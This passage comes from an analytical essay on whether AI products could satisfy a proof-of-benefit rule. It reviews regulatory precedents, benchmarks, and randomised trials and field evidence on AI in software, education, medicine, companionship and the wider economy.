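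The agency thus decided which products needed proof by whether buyers could judge them for themselves, as economic theory suggests. But proof before sale did not guarantee that disinfectants worked. The EPA's inspector general reported in 2010 that a programme to retest registered hospital disinfectants had left more than 40 percent of them untested after nearly 19 years, and that those it tested had a "consistently high failure rate". An AI regulator that copied this approach would also need to retest products after release, since models change more often than disinfectants.

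### Federal agencies' own use of AI

The closest thing to a proof-of-benefit rule for AI in the United States applies to the government's own use of it. In March 2024 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-24-10, that set minimum practices for federal agencies using AI systems that affect people's rights or safety, such as those that help decide who receives a benefit payment. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment stating its purpose and expected benefit.

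The agency had to set measures of success that it could check later, such as lower costs, shorter waits or less risk to life. If it couldn't quantify the benefit, it had to explain why it expected a good result and why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to compare benefits with risks, and could use the system only if the benefits would "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. As written, the memo combined a use rule with parts of a comparative rule and a social rule.

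The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which aims to speed up the adoption of AI. The new memo merges the two earlier categories into one, "high-impact AI", which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must still document the expected benefit, supported by specific metrics or qualitative analysis, and test the system before use. They must also consider costs and get a review from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system. But the new memo drops the instruction not to use a system whose benefits fail to meaningfully outweigh its risks. It instead requires an official to accept the risk in writing, so an agency could comply even if it recorded a small expected benefit and a large risk.

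The early evidence on compliance is discouraging. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to meet the first memo's requirements. That month the government's inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, of which agencies had marked 227 as affecting rights or safety. The budget office had already granted extensions of up to a year for 206 uses. The new memo replaced the first before those extensions ran out, so the stricter test was never enforced for most of the uses marked as affecting rights or safety. The new memo gave agencies until April 2026 to comply.

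Outsiders would find it hard to assess even full compliance. An agency can describe each system's purpose and expected benefit in a sentence or two in its inventory, and neither memo requires it to publish the whole assessment. The agency that wants the system also decides whether the expected benefit is good enough, and can waive the requirements if they would get in the way of its work. An e-cigarette company, by contrast, has to persuade officials who gain nothing from the sale.

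### Advertising claims

Since the early 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required advertisers, which now include AI companies, to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The amount of evidence they need depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could do and the cost of getting proof. A company that says "tests prove" something must have the tests. The commission acts only when a claim comes to its attention.

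The company Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the model had been trained mainly to recognise academic writing, and that it was right only 53 percent of the time in independent tests on general text, which is close to chance. A teacher who relied on it could have accused many honest pupils of cheating. The FTC's final order in August 2025 bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers, but includes no fine.

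In an earlier case, DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission said the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

In both cases the commission had a specific claim to check, but Norway's officials never did. The commission could compare 98 percent accuracy with 53 percent without deciding what benefits society. But even a true accuracy figure would not have shown that schools were better off using the tool.

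## Benchmarks and randomised trials of AI's benefits

Most published evidence about AI models resembles Workado's accuracy figure. Developers give a model a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and report how many it gets right. A benchmark score is a surrogate endpoint, like the heartbeat tracings in the CAST trial, because it stands in for the gains that users care about. Randomised trials can measure those gains directly, but they take months or years, and developers keep replacing the models in the meantime.

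### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to paid work than most benchmarks. It contains 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs, mostly collected from freelancers who had already done the work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, receives the brief and files for each project. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

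In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3 percent according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version had scored 17.9 percent.

AI can do far more of this work than it could a year earlier, but the score doesn't measure how much a client gains. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for $200 or let a model try first, which costs $35 in computing and the client's time to check the result. If the model's work is bad, the client hires the freelancer anyway. On average, the client loses $30 when the model succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, breaks even at 17.5 percent and saves about $48 at 41.3 percent. But if the client overlooks one bad result in ten, and each oversight costs $800, nearly all of the $48 saving disappears. Real clients may overlook more bad results than the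 benchmark's evaluators, who had a finished professional version to compare against.

The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model reads a description of an issue and changes the code, and automatic tests then check the result, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one, and developers began routinely quoting scores on it when they released models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on it.

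OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. The faulty problems, about 82, make up 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore struggle to score above 84 percent, and the best score was already 80.9 percent. Many models probably had seen some answers, since every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some problems. This happens because developers train on the public projects that the problems come from.

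Unlike a drug, a model can learn the answers to its tests, and developers would have a strong reason to let it if approval depended on the score. Keeping the test material private helps, as the Remote Labor Index does with 230 of its 240 projects. But a law passed in 2024 that named SWE-bench Verified as its standard would already need amending.

### Software: slower with AI, then unwilling to work without it

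*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helped skilled programmers with their own work. The research group METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI, mainly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI.

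The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. In fact, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, though they thought it had taken 80. These programmers, who should be among the best judges of an AI tool, were wrong even about whether it saved them time. Their opinions would have been no better proof of benefit than the doctors' letters supporting Panalba.

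*Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises several other trials that found large gains. In one, programmers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a simple web server 55.8 percent faster than those without it. In field experiments with 4,867 developers, AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, and less experienced developers gained more. Access to Copilot raised the weekly number of proposed code changes by 12.9 to 21.8 percent at Microsoft, but by only 7.5 to 8.7 percent at Accenture.

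These results can all be right. An assistant is likely to help more with a small program written from scratch than with a large one that the programmer already knows well. The trials also measured different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. A company free to choose its own measures could probably find one on which its product did well.

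METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The 47 new developers were 4 percent faster, with a margin from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to report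 how long each task had taken. In May METR published a survey instead, according to The Next Web.

Neither estimate was statistically significant, so this trial could not have supported approval of the tools, even though some developers refused to work without them. Their refusal is some evidence of benefit, but the first trial shows that developers can be confident and wrong about whether the tools help. METR suggests remedies such as assigning fixed tasks and running shorter trials at higher pay, which would reduce the selection problem but make the tasks less like the developers' usual work.

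### Education: better practice and worse tests

A trial in a Turkish high school shows that a surrogate measure can be badly misleading in education. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 pupils practising mathematics. One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, a second used a version set up to give hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.

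According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils who used an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than pupils without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on a later unaided test. Pupils who used a version that gave hints solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI.

A regulator who judged the two chatbots by practice scores would easily have passed both. The test scores showed that the ordinary chatbot harmed learning, while the hint version had no detectable harm or benefit. The hint version could therefore have met a safety requirement but failed a proof-of-benefit rule.

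Help from AI can also make people better at working without it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial by Pankiewicz and Baker with 248 students in an introductory programming course at a European university. All the students received the standard feedback, and one group also received GPT-4o's comments on their coding errors. Two months after an initial test, the researchers tested both groups without the AI. The students who had used it finished their assignments significantly faster. The trial did not establish how long this advantage would last.

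One of the longest trials ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied pupils who used Khan Academy, an online practice site, during their remedial mathematics sessions. The site included Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach pupils without giving answers. Over a school year, pupils assigned to the programme gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). A gain of 0.07 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd.

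The AI may have contributed little to that gain, because practice on Khan Academy without AI has produced similar gains. Almost every pupil tried the tutor, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The whole package could pass a test against ordinary remedial lessons even if the AI tutor added no benefit over the same website without AI.

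In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the company's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a larger gain from the same trial, 0.14 standard deviations among pupils below grade level, adjusted to reflect a full year of active participation. Drug law partly supports this approach, since regulators judge a drug by its effects when patients take it as directed. But a school that buys the product gets the smaller gain unless it can persuade pupils to use it.

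*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, which compared the same mathematics software with and without AI. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils took a test one week after practising. The most encouraging results came when pupils had AI help and had to master an exercise before moving on, but these gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material the pupils had practised.

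AI tutors have done well against human tutors in short trials. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi reported on 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils tutored by Google's model under human supervision solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for pupils tutored only by humans.

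*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors and found that only 10 measured what people learned. Only one tested whether they remembered it later or could apply it to unfamiliar material. Many of the others had narrower aims, such as checking the quality of a tutor's replies, but a regulator could not rely on them as proof that pupils benefit.

### Medicine: better notes but no clear gain for patients

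Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses an AI tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency care and missed diagnoses.

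Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0 percent of those whose clinicians did not. These raw rates can mislead because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a margin of error from 13 fewer failures to one more, but the result was not statistically significant.

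Experts were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. But clinicians often disregarded its advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and considered more than 90 percent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians had fully followed it in fewer than 20 percent of cases. Most patients would also have recovered without the tool, which left little room for it to improve their outcomes.

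The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, which would be an unusually large effect for a tool that only gives advice. Detecting a fall to 1.5 percent would have taken more than 30,000 patients on similar assumptions. The researchers estimated that detecting modest changes in rare events such as hospitalisation or death would take more than 100,000.

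This is awkward for a proof-of-benefit rule because the AI cost only four cents per patient. Savings on antibiotics averaged 15 cents, which more than covered the cost of running the model, though not necessarily of installing and maintaining the whole system. At that price, preventing even one treatment failure per 1,000 patients would probably be worthwhile, but a trial of nearly 10,000 patients could not detect a benefit that small.

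### Companionship: compared with what?

The measured benefit of AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends, depends on what they are compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews several trials. In one six-week study, students assigned a wellness companion app improved in emotional and general well-being relative to students without the app. In another experiment, an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

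In another trial, people who texted an AI companion every day became less lonely, but they benefited less than people who texted a randomly chosen human peer. The comparison was not quite fair, since the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

A trial is easiest to pass when the comparison group does nothing, because people may feel better just from having something pleasant to do each day. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) therefore gave its comparison group daily word games during a 21-day trial of the companion app Replika. Comparison with a human peer is a much harder test, but it is unrealistic for many lonely people, who have nobody to text.

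Short trials also cannot show whether AI companions gradually displace human friends. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart, links sustained companionship with chatbots to less human contact and lower well-being. But it did not randomly assign people to use chatbots, so some may have turned to them because they were already unhappy.

### Why trial results go out of date

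Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, so if their results later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the product. A good trial measures the average effect of one version on certain people doing certain tasks. By the time its results appear, people may be using something quite different.

Trials can take longer than developers take to replace their models. The pupils in Turkey used their chatbots in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, and a journal published the results in 2025. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025 and was published on 26 June 2026, according to Epocrates. Anthropic had released Fable 5 earlier that month, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according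 to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and with Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate of about 11 weeks per release, a developer would release nine models during a two-year trial like the one in Tennessee.

AI products change in kind as well as quality. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the main earlier productivity experiments all tested tools that complete a programmer's code or answer questions, not agents that take over a whole task.

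Old results can understate either the benefits or the harms of today's AI. Newer models write better code, so the slowdown measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to how programmers fare now, and METR itself thinks AI had probably begun to speed them up by the end of that year. The harm found in the Turkish school may be more likely to persist as models improve. Pupils seem to have learned less because they relied too heavily on the chatbot, and they would be even more tempted to rely on one that is right more often.

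### AI in the control group and effects on other people

A trial needs a group that does without the product, which is hard to arrange once everybody has a chatbot on their phone. If AI helps every user equally, then

measured effect = true effect × (share of the treatment group using AI − share of the control group using AI).

If everyone in the treatment group uses an AI tutor, but so do 30 percent of the control group, a true gain of 0.2 standard deviations would appear as 0.14, and the trial would need about twice as many people to detect it. If only 60 percent of the treatment group used the tutor, the measured gain would fall to 0.06.

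The Kenyan trial had a mild form of this problem. A configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the AI, and clinicians in the same building could exchange ideas. Both would have made the tool look less useful than it was.

Effects on people outside the trial are harder to detect. FutureEd describes a trial by Alp Sungu, Angela Duckworth and others that followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 of their pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey in spring 2025. Their draft paper is called *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*. Sungu suspects that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the quality suffered. A trial that only asked teachers whether AI had saved them time would have missed any effect on the pupils.

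Competition can produce the opposite error, where a trial measures a benefit that exists only while other people lack the product. A trial might find that job applicants who use AI to write their letters get 20 percent more interviews than those who don't. If employers offer a fixed number of interviews, the extra ones come at the expense of other applicants, and the total is the same as before once everyone has the tool. The trial would support approval under a use rule, but the product would fail a social rule.

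### Telling one model version from the next

Under a comparative rule, a new model would often have to beat last season's model. The smaller the difference between the two, the larger the trial has to be. By the usual conventions, a trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of finding one where none exists. If d is the difference in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

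2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², or about 15.7 ÷ d².

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false findings, and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Because the formula divides by d squared, detecting a difference one quarter as large takes 16 times as many people. Schools often have to assign whole classes instead of individual pupils, which increases the number of pupils needed because classmates tend to have similar scores. The last column assumes classes of 25 in which a tenth of the variation in scores is between classes.

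| Difference (standard deviations) | An average pupil would move from the 50th percentile to the | People per group | People per group if whole classes are assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58th | 390 | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 54th | 1,600 | 5,300 |
| 0.05 | 52nd | 6,300 | 21,000 |

Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.07 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as the programme in Tennessee, and a new version raises them by 50% more. To detect the difference of 0.035, the developer would need about 12,800 pupils in each group, even if it could assign pupils individually. The trial would still have a one in five chance of missing the improvement. It would also take a school year, by which time the developer might have released three or four further versions.

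A large AI company could easily find 25,600 users and use software to assign them to different versions. The obstacle is measuring the right outcome, since a company can count correct practice answers within minutes but must wait months for examination results. A comparative rule for every release would therefore push developers towards quick measures, including the practice scores that were misleading in Turkey.

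*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutors preparing people for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. One of the 12 AI tutors produced gains statistically equivalent to those of an expert human tutor, at roughly 1/918 of the cost per percentage point gained. If a rule required AI to outperform the human tutor, this AI tutor would pass only if the rule counted price. Larger differences are much easier to test, but reliably separating AI tutors that differ by only 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 people per tutor, or 75,000 for all 12.

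A regulator could instead ask for evidence that each new version is not much worse than the last. Ruling out a loss of more than 0.05 standard deviations would take just as many people, about 6,300 per group, if the two versions are equally good. A version that was 0.025 standard deviations worse would still pass about three times in ten, so small losses could build up over a series of releases. Comparing every version with the same fixed alternative, such as a textbook or an older model kept for the purpose, would prevent the standard from slipping.

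## What deployed AI shows about benefit

Once people are using a model, researchers can look for its benefits without running a trial. Employers log what their staff produce, tax authorities record what people earn, and researchers can survey users about what AI is worth to them. These sources cover far more people than any trial. Their main weakness is that people and companies usually choose whether to use AI, and those who do may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect the results.

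### Customer support and programming

A gradual rollout reduces this problem. When a company gives a tool to some workers months before others, researchers can compare changes in output between workers who have it and those still waiting. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used this method to study about 5,000 customer support agents, whose AI assistant suggested replies as they typed. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more problems per hour, according to the summary in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the most skilled agents gained less than the others.

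Problems resolved per hour comes close to measuring what customers want from a support line. Other measures can make a tool look more useful than it is. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not the rate at which they resolved customers' problems. The AI also disrupted the work of the best agents.

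Software companies keep more detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling code changes per engineer within a year. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

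AI may not have caused the whole increase, so he and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started and kept rising with use. By April 2026, developers were producing an estimated 46 percent more changes than they would have without AI. Two stricter methods compared users only with developers who had not yet started. These methods put the average gain since adoption at 14 and 18 percent, but neither result was statistically significant. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

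The extra changes look cheap. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool. If each developer would otherwise have produced about 30 changes (44.3 ÷ 1.46), AI added about 14, at roughly $60 each. That estimate excludes the time people spend checking the code. Changes per reviewer doubled, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent as the company shifted to automated review.

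The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not fall. But He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks shows what the added code accomplished.

### From code written to software used

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at what happened next to the extra code, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI.

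Developers who had adopted every kind of AI tool, including agents that work unsupervised, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (packaged versions others can install).

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple version of their model shows what this implies. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort that turns it into a product, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 before AI arrives. Then

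output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24, and it never exceeds 1.26 however much further A rises. On these assumptions, a model that wrote code ten times faster would add almost no further output unless it also took over some of the human work.

A release benefits people only once someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, has grown since mid-2025, sharply in some. But the total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share never attracts even a modest number of users. The new applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could lie.

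### Time saved in offices

Most office work leaves no record as clear as a code commit, so employers often ask staff how much time AI saves them. In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, for three months. According to the Government Digital Service, they said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year.

The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 staff and observed some people doing set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than those without it. They made slides faster but worse, and analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. Although 72 percent of users were satisfied, the department found no robust evidence that the time they reported saving had made them more productive. It observed only a small number of people, and office assistants have improved since,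 so the evaluation is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about today's tools.

Reported savings are also very uneven. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. More than half of workers did not use AI regularly. Nine percent said it saved them eight or more hours a week, and this group accounted for over half of the reported hours saved. If its members overestimate their savings, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, the national total could be far too high.

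### Wages and jobs in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, which don't depend on anyone's impression of how much time AI saves. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

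They found no average effect on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out any effect larger than 2 percent. The same was true of daily chatbot users and of people who reported large productivity gains.

The chatbots may still have been useful. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the earlier version of the study by Humlum and Vestergaard, reports an average time saving of about 3 percent. If workers received half of that gain as pay, their earnings would rise by 1.5 percent, too little for the study to detect. Most users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, so employers or customers may have gained instead. The researchers could not check this because their data on company finances ended in 2022.

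Later Danish records show a change in employment, though not in wages. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, studied firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 percent below its earlier trend, relative to similar firms that did not use AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers, which hired fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such gap at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, but their records end a year earlier.

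Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may adopt AI as part of a wider plan to stay small. It is also unclear whether the gap is a good thing. If the firms produced as much with fewer people, they became more productive, but some of that gain was a loss to people they would otherwise have hired. About half of the firms using AI said it was not yet profitable.

### National productivity and company profits

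The broadest measure of benefit is output per hour across the economy. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). A single quarter can mislead, though, and growth over the full year to that quarter was 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

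U.S. productivity growth rose from about 1.3 percent a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, but CSIS doubts that new technology explains the difference. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, was more optimistic in March 2026, seeing signs of AI gains in newly revised figures.

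Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large" (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman, 2026). *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports that Furman had suggested in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. American productivity grew by roughly 14 percent over that period, so half a point is very hard to pick out. Yet half a percent of an economy of about $34 trillion is $170 billion a year, so a benefit can far exceed the cost of any trial and still barely show up in national statistics.

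Furman also estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures measure spending on AI rather than benefit from it, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever gains from the models it runs.

Companies give mixed accounts of AI's benefits. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, which found that 69 percent of firms use AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption at American firms as widespread but shallow, and finds that measured gains lag behind those executives perceive. In an August 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown.

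Profit is a poor measure of social benefit. A bank that uses AI to take customers from a rival raises its own profit, but the rival's falls. If every bank uses AI to cut costs and competition forces them to lower their fees, customers gain but no bank's profit rises.

### What people would accept to go without AI

GDP largely misses the value of free products. Economists try to measure it as consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500.

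The share who refuse at each price traces out a demand curve. In an earlier survey presented by Collis, 56 percent of users would have kept AI rather than take $1, 42 percent rather than take $20, and 12 percent rather than take $400. The area under such a curve gives the average payment that users would need. In March 2026 it was $124.50 a month, and the researchers estimated that there were 115.33 million adult users. The annual total is

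$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users; the average value per user fell slightly.

A minority of users account for most of the total. Half would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 percent refused even $500. The researchers stopped at $500 to be cautious and counted each of these refusals as exactly $500, which contributes $60 (0.12 × $500) to the average of $124.50. If they had gone up to $1,000 and the same people had still refused, the average would have been $60 higher. The total therefore depends heavily on people whose true valuation nobody measured.

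The answers were also hypothetical, and people may say they would refuse money that they would accept in practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their figure leaves out harms and benefits to others.

More important for a regulator, the question covers all AI tools together. Respondents used 2.6 of them on average, and the researchers found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Someone who would want $100 to give up every chatbot might give up any one of them for almost nothing, because they could use the others instead. The $183 billion is an estimate of what American consumers gain from having AI at all, and it doesn't measure what they would lose if a regulator held back the next model.

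### Does wide use prove benefit?

Many people would say that this measurement is unnecessary. By late 2025, 56 percent of American adults were using generative AI, according to a survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. People who keep using it week after week have tried it on their own problems, so a regulator would need a good reason to overrule them. A trial measures a few outcomes that a researcher chose in advance, while users weigh everything they care about, including thousands of small uses that nobody will study.

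The argument is strongest where users can check the result, pay for the tool themselves and can easily stop using it. A programmer who pays for a coding agent and renews the subscription after a year probably benefits from it. But some users have little choice. He and colleagues note that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. Users also misjudge quality, as the Turkish pupils' practice scores and the British office pilots suggest.

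Some people use a product more than they would like to. Before the 2018 American elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The median user wanted about $100 to do this, but those who left reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed. They also knew less about the news, so Facebook had some benefit, but a survey of how much money users wanted in exchange for leaving would have counted the full $100 as benefit. Companion chatbots are the AI products most likely to raise the same problem.

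AI tools can also create extra work for people other than the user. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 software developers, and 77.8 percent said they had more proposed changes to review since AI-written ones became common. A programmer who submits twice as many changes may be delighted with the tool even though the volunteer who has to review them gains nothing. Counting users, or asking them what AI is worth, leaves out the reviewer's extra work.

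People may also use a product mainly because others do. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product trap, and tested for it with more than 1,000 university students in 2023. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. An ordinary survey of how much money people would accept to give up a product would count the $59 as a benefit, even though the average student would have preferred that nobody at the university used the app.

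AI could create similar traps where people compete, such as when job applicants use it to try to win one of a fixed number of interviews. If each of 1,000 applicants would have to be paid $20 to stop using AI while the others continued, a survey would measure $20,000 of benefit, even though AI had added no interviews. A person who asks a chatbot how to fix a tap benefits whether or not the neighbours use chatbots, so traps probably affect only some uses. Researchers could find out which ones by asking students or job applicants Bursztyn's second question about AI.

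### Which rules this evidence could satisfy

None of this evidence would suit every version of a proof-of-benefit rule.

| Evidence | What it could support | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' reports of time saved | A claims rule, if the claim is only that users report saving time | Whether they really save time |
| Gradual rollout within a company | A claims rule or a use rule, for that kind of work | Other uses, and often the value of the extra output |
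| Pay and employment records | Part of a social rule | Gains to employers and customers |
| National productivity | Part of a social rule, for AI as a whole | The contribution of any one model |
| Willingness-to-accept surveys | Part of a social rule, for AI as a whole | Harm to others, traps and compulsive use |

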